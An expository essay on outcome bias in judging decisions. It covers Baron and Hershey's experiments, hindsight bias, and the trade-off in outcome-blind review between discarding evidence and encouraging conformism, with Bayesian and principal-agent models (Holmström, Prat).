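# The costs of judging decisions without their outcomes, and designs that reveal outcomes in stages

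## Why judges are kept from seeing how a decision turned out

Outcome-blind evaluation means judging a decision, a plan or a piece of work without knowing its result. Some scientific journals, forensic laboratories and case reviewers use versions of it because people tend to rate a decision lower when they know it ended badly and higher when they know it ended well, even if the result was due to luck. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for letting a result change the rating of a decision when the result adds no information about how good the decision was.

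Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, give the example of a driver who parks on a slope and leaves the handbrake off. Observers judge the driver harshly if the car rolls away and runs someone over, but nobody thinks about it again if the car stays put. The driver took the same risk with the same knowledge in both cases, and only luck differed. A process verdict is a judgment of how well someone made a decision, given what they could know at the time, and the driver deserves the same one whether or not the car moves.

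### Baron and Hershey's experiments

The standard evidence for outcome bias comes from five experiments in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). Decision analysts already considered it elementary that a decision is "a bet", as the psychologist Ward Edwards put it, and that an evaluator should judge it by the stakes and the odds, not the result. Baron and Hershey wanted to know whether people outside that profession judge decisions the same way.

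In Experiment 1, 20 undergraduates read 15 short medical cases and rated the decision in each from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) through 0 (the decision and its opposite equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions asked them to rate the decision itself and the quality of thinking behind it. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students read two versions of this case at different points in the list, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. They gave the physician's decision an average rating of 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

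The list contained seven such pairs, alike except for the ending, and across them success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. In 46.4% of the comparisons, a student gave both versions the same rating. Many students said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which would shrink the gap. One pair, about a physician who ordered a worthless test, showed no sign of the bias, with a rating of 1.15 after a cure and 1.20 after a failure.

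The gap counts as a bias only if the outcome gave the students no legitimate evidence about the decision. In a real hospital, a death might be evidence that the physician had overlooked something. Baron and Hershey use the term "actor information" for what the decision maker knew and the judge does not. An outcome can be fair evidence where such information exists, so they tried to write cases without any. The students had the same 8% figure as the physician.

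Some students may still have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, or assumed that the physician also performed the procedure. To address both possibilities in Experiment 4, the researchers told 29 new subjects that other hospital staff carried out the procedure and that the physician knew no more than the subjects did. They counted only the decision ratings of subjects who agreed that outcomes should not matter. The bias was 2.90 points on a scale from −30 to 30, compared with 3.5 to 5 points in Experiment 2, which used the same scale and many of the same cases. Suspicions about skill or private knowledge may therefore explain some of the earlier effect, but the samples are too small to be sure.

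Gambles leave even less room for such suspicions. In one item of Experiment 3, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. Subjects rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the certain $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won it, even though he received the same $200 either way.

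Experiment 5 compared how good reasoning and good luck affected judgments of a decision maker. Each of 111 students in a class on decision making read about a fellow student who chose card decks for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two of the four conditions, the fellow student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of reds, than after a red one. The subjects nonetheless judged the fellow student by the winnings. Of the 29 who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the fellow student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

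Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in Experiment 1 whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven showed the bias anyway, including four who believed they had kept the outcome out of their ratings.

Eight students are too few to show what people in general believe, and in a much larger replication most participants said that outcomes *should* count. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 online participants, each of whom read only one version. The bias was large, with the physician's decision rated 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and their average rating was still higher after success (1.71)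 than after failure (0.96). Participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Even so, an organisation that hides results cannot assume that its judges will understand why.

Neither experiment included a group that rated the bypass decision without knowing the outcome, as Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge. It is therefore unclear whether success raises ratings of a decision, failure lowers them, or both.

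The causes of outcome bias are also only partly clear. Baron and Hershey suspected that people apply a useful rule of thumb, that bad results come from bad decisions, to cases where it does not hold. They also thought that a death during surgery would draw attention to the arguments against operating. In Experiment 2 they tested the second idea by asking 41 subjects how much each argument mattered. The outcome changed the answers as predicted when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. Some people also seem to treat luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

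### How hindsight bias differs

Hindsight bias leads people who learn that something happened to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a short passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible endings. Some read only the passage, while others also read one of the endings, stated as fact whether or not it was true. One group that read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while students who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Across all the passages and endings Fischhoff tested, reporting an ending raised its judged probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

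Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. The average rise was still 9.2 points, so the instruction made almost no difference.

Outcome bias can occur even when a judge doesn't overestimate how predictable the outcome was. A judge may accept that the risk of death was exactly 8% and still think less of the physician because the patient died, which is why Baron and Hershey stated the risk in the case. Outside the laboratory, reviewers aren't given the risk, so hindsight bias and outcome bias can add up. A reviewer who learns of a death may decide that anyone could have seen it coming, blame the physician for not seeing it, and then judge the physician even more harshly because the patient died.

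Attempts to replicate the 1975 paper on hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated the test in which people try to ignore the ending, with 431 Brazilians, and found no significant difference and a pooled effect of only 0.12. The strength of the effect in this task is therefore in doubt, but the evidence for hindsight bias in general is broader. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), researchers have found it in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, and warning people about it has no discernible effect. If warnings don't work, an obvious alternative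 is to withhold the outcome.

### Outcome bias among professionals

Supervising doctors, unlike students and online volunteers, are trained to judge medical decisions. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) tested 62 of them in Rotterdam. Each supervisor graded a trainee's reasoning in six written cases. In one, the trainee assumed that a breathless patient had pneumonia and prescribed antibiotics without considering a clot in the lung. The patient recovered in one version and got worse because of a clot in the other. The trainee's oversight was the same in both, yet the average grade across the six cases was 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. Dutch schools and universities set the pass mark at 6, so a bad outcome moved the average grade from a pass to a fail. About 97% of the supervisors' written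 comments concerned the trainee's process rather than the result, so someone reading them would have had little reason to suspect that the outcome had influenced the grade.

Expertise may weaken the bias. Lea and colleagues showed 212 people three hospital incidents and varied only the harm to the patient. Ratings of staff responsibility rose modestly, from 2.99 out of 5 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death. Participants chose punitive recommendations 42 times after little or no harm and 67 times after a death. Patient-safety experts were affected less than the others, but they were still affected. Participants also thought it more important to investigate a death, which need not be a bias, since a death gives a hospital good reason to investigate. Their ratings of how avoidable the incident was did not change with the harm, so hindsight probably does not explain the other differences.

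Both biases appeared together in *Using case vignettes*, a separate study of emergency physicians and general practitioners. In three of four cases, doctors who read that the case ended badly were more likely to call the care inadequate and also thought the bad ending more probable. The fourth case, a headache with a rare complication, showed no significant difference. Lewis and Simmons (2019) list demonstrations of outcome bias outside medicine, in business, finance, sport, public safety, the military and judgments of ethics.

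### Hiding the result

Outcome-blind evaluation keeps judges from learning how a decision turned out so that the outcome cannot sway them. Some journals now review a study's proposal before anyone has done the research. *Registered Reports Community Feedback* (Meghreblian, 2023) describes how they commit at that point to publishing the finished work. Some forensic laboratories have examiners analyse a trace from a crime scene before they see the suspect's sample, which could suggest the expected answer. When an organisation reviews a past decision, the organiser can end the case file at the point where the decision was made.

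A milder form of case review shows reviewers the outcome and asks them to set it aside. The Colorado Division of Probation Services, in *Trust the process not the product* (2019), advises reviewers to consider what was known at the time of a decision before giving feedback. This is a sound standard, but it probably does little to keep the outcome from influencing reviewers, given how little Fischhoff's students gained from trying to ignore what they knew.

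There are two objections to never showing the judge the result. The first is that it discards evidence. When the decision maker knew things the judge does not, a bad result may be the only sign that something was wrong with the decision, and a judge who never sees the result will miss it. The second is that a doctor or manager who knows reviewers will see only the choice has a reason to choose what reviewers expect of a competent person, even when private knowledge of the case favors a different choice. Neither objection means that the judge should see the result from the start. The judge can write down a verdict on the decision process before seeing the result, and that verdict stays on record.

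## What an outcome reveals about the decision behind it

A nurse leaves the rail down on a patient's bed, and a supervisor later has to judge whether this was careless. The nurse could see whether the patient was restless, but the supervisor has only a written report that doesn't say. If the patient falls out of bed, the fall makes it more likely that the patient was restless and that the nurse had good reason to raise the rail. A supervisor who never learns about the fall lacks this evidence.

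Baron and Hershey use a case like this, from an earlier study of nurses, to explain when an outcome is fair evidence about a decision. They sort information about the possible results and their likelihood into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision maker knows, which here includes how the patient was sleeping. Judge information is what only the judge knows when evaluating the decision, and it usually includes the outcome. Joint information is what both know.

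The nurse did not know that the patient would fall, so the fall itself cannot make the decision worse. It matters only because it changes what the supervisor should believe about the information the nurse had when deciding. It is evidence about the probabilities the nurse faced, but not about how much the nurse valued each possible result.

### The argument that hiding outcomes discards evidence

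The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Whether a decision was sound depends on what the decision maker knew at the time.
2. The judge does not know all of this.
3. Among decisions that look alike to the judge, sound ones turn out well more often than unsound ones.
4. The outcome therefore changes the probability that the decision was sound.
5. A judge who gives relevant evidence its correct weight is more accurate, on average, with that evidence than without it.
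6. Hiding the outcome therefore makes such a judge less accurate.

People who favor blinding can accept that a decision's soundness depends on what the decision maker knew, since outcome bias is a bias only by that standard. That standard also answers the complaint that using the outcome is unfair to people who could not have foreseen it, because the supervisor uses the fall to work out what the nurse could see and still judges the nurse by that.

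How much an outcome reveals about a decision depends on what else the judge knows. In Baron and Hershey's bypass experiment, the students knew everything the physician knew, so they could learn nothing about the decision from the patient's death. When a judge knows only the outcome, Baron and Hershey think it reasonable to start by assuming that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident resulted from bad decisions. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive the judge. A nurse who writes the report can more easily leave out the patient's restlessness than hide a fall.

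Sound decisions are usually more likely to turn out well, but a very good result can count against a decision. An investor who triples a client's money in a year may have taken risks that no careful investor would take.

Legal scholars have made similar arguments about trials, where juries often judge conduct after something has gone wrong. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that courts have focused on keeping outcomes from biasing jurors and neglected the value of outcomes as evidence. She proposes testing whether one side's alleged facts were more likely to produce the outcome than the other's. A court then weighs the outcome's value as evidence against the risk of prejudice. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, separates two steps in the reasoning. The outcome changes the judge's own estimate of the risk, and that estimate is then evidence of what someone else's estimate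 was.

Even hindsight bias may be partly reasonable. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* defends the feeling of having "kind of expected" an event, for people who are unsure what they used to think and who trust their own judgment. Suppose someone cannot remember whether they gave an event a 40% or a 70% chance, and considers the two equally likely. If their estimates are generally accurate, the event is more likely to happen when they said 70%. Once it happens, their best guess about their earlier estimate should therefore rise from 55% to about 59%. A judge can reason the same way about a decision maker's estimate. The defense is weaker for Fischhoff's students because, as Baron and Hershey note, they had the same information as the people whose answers they were trying to match, apart from the outcome.

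### How far one outcome should move a judge

Suppose a bank officer meets a borrower and approves a loan, and a reviewer later judges that decision from the file alone. Before learning whether the borrower repaid, the reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance the decision was sound. Suppose also that borrowers repay 80% of loans when the decision was sound and 50% when it was not.

The borrower defaults. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the decision was sound is now

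(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48.

The reviewer at first thought the decision was probably sound, but now thinks it almost equally likely to be sound or unsound. Repayment would have raised the probability that it was sound only to 0.79, because borrowers often repay after unsound decisions too.

The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome after a sound decision divided by its probability after an unsound one. For a default, this ratio is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Multiplying the initial 7-to-3 odds that the decision was sound by 0.4 reduces them to slightly less than even.

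A reviewer can learn much more from several outcomes than from one. If the officer approved ten comparable loans and borrowers repaid five, the reviewer multiplies the odds that the officer's decisions were sound by 1.6 for each repayment and 0.4 for each default. The probability that they were sound falls from 0.7 to about 0.20. Six repayments would have lowered it to 0.50, and seven would have raised it to 0.80. This calculation assumes that the officer used the same method for all ten loans, so that the decisions were all sound or all unsound, and that one default did not make another more likely.

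If the reviewer sat in on the interview and knows everything the officer knew, the reviewer can work out the risk of default from those facts. That risk is the same whether the reviewer thinks approving the loan was wise or foolish. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the probability should stay at 0.7 whether or not the borrower defaults, and changing it in response to the outcome would be outcome bias.

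A run of defaults may still show that a type of borrower is riskier than anyone thought, just as a card drawn from the unknown deck in Baron and Hershey's last experiment is a clue to the rest of that deck. The bank should then lend differently in the future, but the defaults do not make the earlier loans bad decisions if the officer had no way to know of the risk.

### Hershey and Baron against Lipshitz

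Psychologists have disagreed about whether judging a decision by its outcome is a bias when the judge may lack relevant information. Lipshitz's *Either a medal or a corporal* reports a study in which officers in the Israel Defense Forces evaluated four versions of a military case. The decision maker obeyed orders in two versions and rightly disobeyed them in the other two. Each choice succeeded once and failed once. The officers considered the successful decisions more justified. They may have been biased, or they may have supposed that a commander who succeeded had noticed something the written case left out.

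Hershey and Baron (*Judgment by outcomes*, 1992) criticized research on the habit of judging decisions by their outcomes for not establishing that it is a bias. Lipshitz (*Judgment by Outcomes*, 1995) replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of arguing that a wet street proves it rained because rain makes the street wet. The probabilistic version would be that a decision was probably bad because it ended badly and bad decisions tend to end badly.

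That inference is a fallacy because it ignores how likely the decision was to be sound in the first place. If the bank's reviewer had started at a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7, a default would have lowered it only to 0.78, and the decision would still probably have been sound. But it is reasonable to conclude that a decision is *less likely* to have been sound because it ended badly. This weaker inference is enough to support the criticism, since it gives a judge without full information a legitimate reason to rate failures lower. On this point Hershey and Baron have the better argument.

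Lipshitz also replied that researchers can study judging by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias. This is reasonable for a psychologist who wants to know how people judge. Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013), in *The outcome effect*, a review of accounting research, likewise ask whether such research needs to distinguish bias from legitimate inference to be justified. But anyone deciding whether to hide outcomes needs that distinction, because hiding them removes the legitimate inference along with the bias. Mertins and colleagues call for research on how evaluators can use the relevant information in outcomes without misusing it.

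### Holmström's informativeness principle

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) contains a theorem about when additional evidence is worth using. In its model, an employer (the principal) cannot see how hard an employee (the agent) works. The employer can base pay on the payoff *x* from the work, which depends on both effort and luck. The question is when pay should also depend on another signal *y*, such as a supervisor's report.

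Let *a* stand for effort, and let *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) be the joint probability density of the payoff and the signal at a given level of effort. The signal is uninformative if this density splits into two parts,

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*),

for almost every *x* and *y*. Effort appears only in *h*, which does not contain *y*. Once the principal knows the payoff, the signal therefore adds nothing about effort. The informativeness principle is that a contract using both *x* and *y* can make both parties strictly better off than the best contract using *x* alone if and only if the density does not split in this way.

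The proof makes several assumptions. The agent dislikes risk, and the agent's utility is the benefit of money minus a separate cost of effort. Both parties agree on the probabilities, and the agent acts before learning anything about luck. More effort shifts payoffs upward but does not change the range of possible payoffs. Under the best contract based on *x*, the agent has a single best level of effort, which is neither the lowest nor the highest possible. The signal costs nothing to obtain or use.

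Holmström then lets the agent privately learn something before acting, which is the case closest to actor information. An uninformative signal is still worthless and an informative one is still valuable, except in rare coincidences.

In a blind review, the judge already has a verdict on the process and has to decide whether to add the outcome. The principle applies here if the principal doesn't mind risk, as in the version in Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The outcome is then worth adding to a contract based on the verdict unless the verdict already captures everything the outcome could reveal about what the agent did.

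Sometimes only part of an outcome is evidence about the decision behind it. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. If precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the thieves take, the insurer should charge the customer a fixed amount for any break-in and pay for the rest of the loss. Similarly, if nobody knows whether the driver who parked on a slope set the handbrake, the car rolling away is strong evidence that the driver did not, but whether it then hits someone is no further evidence.

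The principle concerns incentives, so it is less helpful to a judge than it may seem. In Holmström's model, the principal already knows which action the contract will lead the agent to take, so there is "nothing to infer" from the outcome. The best contract still pays more for outcomes that would be evidence of effort, because this gives the agent a reason to work. A review panel judging whether a past decision was sound has a different problem, although both problems depend on the likelihood ratio.

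The principle also doesn't indicate how valuable a signal is, as Holmström acknowledges, and later work has narrowed the principle. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal can be worthless when limits on pay, such as a rule that the agent can't lose money, prevent the principal from acting on it. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a new condition for cases where it is not enough to check only small changes in effort, as Holmström's proof does.

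Rewarding an outcome can also distort behavior when an agent has several tasks. Holmström describes how managers at the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales goals, opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. In such jobs, it can be best not to reward something even when the employer can measure it perfectly. Courts may face a related problem. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* examines how admitting some evidence, even when it is relevant, can distort people's incentives to comply with the law.

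### How much overweighting a judge can afford

The argument against blinding assumes a judge who gives the outcome its correct weight. Real judges often give it too much, but a judge who overweights it somewhat can still be more accurate than one who never sees it.

Let *q* be the true quality of a decision and *m* the best estimate a judge can make from the file alone. Let *z* be the surprise in the outcome, meaning how much better or worse it was than the file suggested. The surprise averages zero and is uncorrelated with anything in the file. A blind judge gives the rating *m*, and a judge who sees the outcome gives *m* + *wz*, where *w* is the weight on the surprise. The second judge's average squared error is

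E[(*q* − *m*)²] − 2*w* Cov(*q* − *m*, *z*) + *w*² Var(*z*).

The weight that makes this as small as possible is *w*\* = Cov(*q* − *m*, *z*) / Var(*z*). Subtracting the blind judge's error, E[(*q* − *m*)²], leaves a difference of

Var(*z*) · *w* · (*w* − 2*w*\*).

When the correct weight is positive, this difference is negative only if *w* is between zero and 2*w*\*. In that range, the judge who sees the outcome is more accurate than the blind judge. At one and a half times the correct weight, the judge gets three-quarters of the possible gain in accuracy. At three times the correct weight, the judge loses three times as much accuracy as a judge using the correct weight would gain.

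In the loan example, the correct response is to move from 0.7 to 0.48 after a default and to 0.79 after repayment. A reviewer who moves twice as far, to about 0.27 or 0.88, is exactly as accurate on average as one who never learns the outcome. A reviewer who moves even further would be more accurate on average without knowing the outcome.

The weight *w* has to include every way the outcome affects the rating, such as a default making the file look more alarming in hindsight. Inconsistency between judges also reduces the benefit of knowing the outcome. Even if their weights are correct on average, the benefit disappears once the standard deviation of those weights is as large as the correct weight.

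When the judge already knows everything the decision maker knew, as in Baron and Hershey's experiments, the correct weight for the outcome is zero, and any weight makes the judge less accurate. Those experiments therefore cannot show whether people give outcomes more than twice the correct weight in ordinary reviews, where outcomes deserve some weight. Baron and Hershey suspect that people overweight relevant outcomes too, but they did not measure this. Measuring it would require comparing the ratings of blind and informed judges with an independent measure of how good each decision was.

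### Presumptive blinding

Ballantyne and Celniker, in *No Peeking* (2024), argue that scientific peer reviewers should not see information they can't reliably use, even if an ideal reviewer would benefit from it. They call information task-relevant if it is good evidence on the question the reviewer has to answer, and task-irrelevant if it is not. Under their norm of presumptive blinding, journals should hide task-irrelevant information unless hiding it has a significant downside.

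An author's track record is the hardest case for Ballantyne and Celniker. Suppose a reviewer knows that 95% of an author's past papers were good, and that the reviewer's own judgments of papers are right less often than that. Trusting the record would then lead to better decisions than reading the paper blind. Ballantyne and Celniker accept this in theory but still classify the record as task-irrelevant, because real reviewers can't tell when to trust it. The author may have changed topic, methods or collaborators, or may have stopped working as hard after a promotion. The public record also leaves out papers that journals rejected.

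In a study of submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making, reviewers who knew the authors' names favored senior coauthors and disfavored Asian authors. Their reviews were no better than blind ones at predicting expert ratings of quality, attendance at the talks or later publication.

Some of these reasons do not apply to outcomes. A change of topic or collaborators matters for a track record, which concerns an author's other papers, but not for an outcome, which comes from the decision under review. A bank also knows what happened to all its loans, including the ones that failed.

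The difficulty of knowing when to trust the evidence does carry over. The reviewer in the loan example knew how often borrowers repay after sound and unsound decisions, but most reviewers do not. Suppose a recession had cut the repayment rate from 80% to 50% after sound decisions, and from 50% to 30% after unsound ones. Five repayments out of ten would then raise the probability that the officer's decisions were sound from 0.7 to about 0.85, but a reviewer who did not allow for the recession would lower it to 0.20. Comparing the officer with colleagues who lent in the same year would help, and Holmström recommends such comparisons for separating performance from luck.

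Cases may also be selected for review because of their outcomes. Baron and Hershey observe that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. If a hospital reviews only cases that ended badly and finds that 70% of those decisions were sound, that figure already takes the bad outcomes into account, so a reviewer who starts from it and lowers it because the patient died is counting the death twice. Similarly, ten loans are a fair sample of an officer's work only if nobody picked them because some had defaulted.

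Ballantyne and Celniker point out that a study's data can be irrelevant while a reviewer judges its methods but relevant at a later stage, when the question has changed. The bank could make the same distinction. Its reviewer can judge whether the officer reasoned well from the facts in the file without knowing about the default, but the default is evidence about whether the officer missed or concealed something outside the file.

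The case for presumptive blinding is therefore strongest for a single decision when nobody knows the relevant success rates, because hiding the outcome then removes little useful information. In the loan example, learning what happened to one loan would reduce even a perfect reviewer's average squared error by only about 9%. With ten loans the reduction is about 55%, and a bank with thousands of past loans can estimate repayment rates and compare them across officers. Ballantyne and Celniker's claim that real evaluators will never know when to rely on a track record is too strong for an organization with that much data. It could keep its reviewers blind to each outcome and still use the full record to decide which officers' decisions need a closer look.

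## Why people judged only on their choices play safe

Suppose a bank doesn't tell its reviewers whether borrowers repay, and its loan officers know that promotion depends on what those reviewers think. After interviewing an applicant with a poor file, an officer is convinced that the applicant will repay. The reviewers will see the file but not the interview, so a refusal is easier to defend than an approval, and the officer may refuse the loan.

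Conformism means ignoring one's own evidence to choose what others expect a competent person to choose. The loss of evidence worsens only the judgment of a decision, but conformism also worsens the decision itself.

### Prat's model

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) analyzes an expert who makes one decision on behalf of a judge. The state of the world *x* is either 0 or 1, and *p* is the probability that it is 1. The expert chooses an action *a*, also 0 or 1. The consequence *u* is 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise.

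Before choosing, the expert receives a private signal *y* about the state. Experts are either able (*g*) or less able (*b*), and *γ* is the share who are able. Let *q*(*x*, *θ*) be the probability that an expert of type *θ* receives the signal *y* = 1 when the state is *x*. Able experts receive the correct signal more often in both states. Experts who follow their signal are right more often than experts who always choose the likelier state.

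The judge never sees the signal, and nobody, including the expert, knows the expert's type. The expert wants only to raise the judge's belief that they are able, perhaps because the judge will later decide whether to keep them. Because pay cannot depend on results, Holmström's conclusion that extra information never hurts an employer does not apply here.

### A worked example

Let *a* = 1 be the conventional choice, and suppose it is right with probability *p* = 0.7. Able experts read the situation correctly 90% of the time and less able experts 60% of the time, whichever choice is right. The two types are equally common.

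If the judge sees only the choice and experts follow their evidence, an able expert makes the conventional choice with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. For a less able expert, the probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The conventional choice is therefore mildly good news about ability, and the judge's belief that the expert is able becomes

0.66 / (0.66 + 0.54) = 0.55.

After the unconventional choice, it is 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.46) = 0.425.

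An expert whose evidence points away from convention can gain 0.125 by hiding it, so everyone makes the conventional choice, which is right 70% of the time. The judge learns nothing about who is able, because able and less able experts make the same choice. The model allows other patterns of behavior in which choices reveal nothing, but this one is the best of them for the judge.

Now suppose the judge also sees the result. The belief becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 after a right choice and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 after a wrong one. When an expert's evidence contradicts convention, the evidence is right with probability 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175) = 0.5625. Following it gives an expected belief of

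0.5625 × 0.6 + 0.4375 × 0.2 = 0.425,

while conforming gives only 0.375. Experts therefore follow their evidence and are right 75% of the time. The five-point improvement comes entirely from the 40% of cases in which evidence and convention disagree. In those cases experts are right 56% of the time instead of 44%.

Conformism under a blind judge depends on the expert's evidence being private. If the officer could put the interview in the file, a reviewer could check whether the decision fitted it. Conformism also depends on experts caring only about reputation. In this example, conforming raises the judge's belief that an expert is able by 0.125 and lowers the expert's probability of being right by 0.125. So experts would always follow their evidence only if they cared about being right at least as much as they cared about having a judge who is certain they are able rather than one who is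 certain they are not. Many doctors and engineers may care that much. Experts who know something about their own ability also have less reason to conform, although Prat reports that the main results still hold.

### Seeing the choice and seeing the result are complements

Judges don't always learn the result of a decision. Let *ρ*ᵤ be the probability that the judge sees the consequence and *ρ*ₐ the probability that the judge sees the action. Prat proves that for a given *ρ*ᵤ, experts stop following their evidence when *ρ*ₐ is above a certain ceiling, and that this ceiling never falls as *ρ*ᵤ rises. Prat writes, "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." The two kinds of observation are complements in the sense that a judge who is more likely to see results can more safely look at choices.

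In the worked example, an expert with unconventional evidence gains 0.125 by conforming when the judge sees only the choice, and loses 0.05 whenever the judge sees the result. The expert therefore follows the evidence if

0.05 *ρ*ᵤ ≥ 0.125 (1 − *ρ*ᵤ) *ρ*ₐ.

If the judge always sees the choice, they must also see the result at least 5/7 of the time, or about 71%, to keep experts from conforming. If the judge sees half of all results, they can see the choice at most 40% of the time. If the judge never sees results, any chance of seeing the choice is enough to make experts conform.

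The same calculation applies when an expert's standing is a weighted average of a blind verdict and a verdict that takes the result into account. Experts follow their evidence only if the blind verdict's weight is at most 2/7, or about 29%. The exact threshold is specific to this example, but throughout the model a blind verdict does little harm when it has little weight relative to the verdict that takes the result into account.

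Prat concludes that organizations should not reveal an action before its consequences are visible, and points to open-government laws that fit this advice. In Sweden, which has the oldest such law, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. Outcome-blind review reveals the action first, so it carries the risk Prat describes, that people will play safe, unless they expect the result to count later.

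### When the conformist choice is the bold one

Conforming protects a reputation, but the conforming choice may not be the cautious one. In an earlier version of *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2004) gives the example of a fund manager who can buy either blue chips (shares in large established companies) or shares in small technology firms. Each is equally likely to do better, and half of all managers are able. Able managers always recognize when technology shares will do better, but when blue chips will do better, their evidence is no more reliable than a coin toss. Less able managers' evidence is never better than a coin toss.

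Suppose an investor sees both the portfolio and the return, and expects managers to follow their evidence. A manager who buys technology shares has a 2/3 probability of being able if those shares do better than blue chips, and 1/2 if they do not. A manager who buys blue chips has a 1/2 probability of being able if blue chips do better, and zero if they do not, because no able manager would have missed a boom in technology shares. Buying technology shares never makes a manager look worse than buying blue chips, so managers are tempted to buy them even when their evidence favors blue chips. The investor can no longer reliably infer from the portfolio what the manager knew. In equilibrium, managers ignore their evidence and are right half the time.

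If the investor sees only the return, managers follow their evidence and are right 5/8 of the time. The investor sees the return in both cases, but does better without also seeing the portfolio.

Seeing the choice did no such damage in the worked example once the judge also saw the result. The difference lies in where ability matters. Let *q̄*₀ and *q̄*₁ be the average probabilities, across both types of expert, of receiving the signal *y* = 1 in states 0 and 1. When the judge sees both action and consequence, experts can follow their evidence in equilibrium if and only if

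[*p* / (1 − *p*)] · [*q̄*₀ / *q̄*₁] ≤ [*q*(0, *b*) − *q*(0, *g*)] / [*q*(1, *g*) − *q*(1, *b*)] ≤ [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · [(1 − *q̄*₀) / (1 − *q̄*₁)].

The middle term compares how much ability improves the evidence in state 0 with how much it does in state 1. In the worked example it equals 1, which lies between the limits of about 0.78 and 7. For the fund managers it is zero, below the lower limit of 2/3. When an expert's accuracy is the same in both states, the term is always 1 and the condition holds whenever the evidence is worth following. So hiding the choice from a judge who sees results helps only when ability matters much more in some situations than in others.

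A promise not to look at the portfolio can also be hard to keep, because once the manager has invested, the investor could learn more about the manager by looking. Prat shows that the investor tends to be most tempted to look when managers who expect the investor to look will conform.

Prat cites a 1992 study by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny as possible evidence. It found that US pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds did. Pension fund clients talk to managers about their strategies, while mutual fund clients mostly look at yearly returns. The finding fits the model, but it isn't a strong test because the two kinds of fund differ in too many other ways.

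### When showing the result does not help

A bank learns whether borrowers repay the loans it makes, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model this situation. An expert recommends either a safe option, which reveals nothing about the expert, or a risky one, which visibly succeeds or fails if the organization tries it. Let *G* be the value to the expert of the reputation gained from a success, *L* the value lost after a failure, and *b* any bonus for success. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

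*L* / (*G* + *b* + *L*).

If a failure harms an expert twice as much as a success helps, the expert needs a 67% chance of success to justify taking the risk. A bonus for success equal to the gain from a success lowers this to 50%. Lukyanov and Vlasova also show that experts become more cautious as their reputation grows, provided that the harm from failure grows relative to the benefit of success.

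The worked example changes in the same way if the conventional choice has no visible result. An expert with unconventional evidence can still expect a belief of 0.425 from the judge after following that evidence, but can now expect 0.55 by conforming, because no result can prove the expert wrong. Everyone therefore conforms again. In this example, showing results to the judge prevents conformism only if the conventional choice can also visibly fail.

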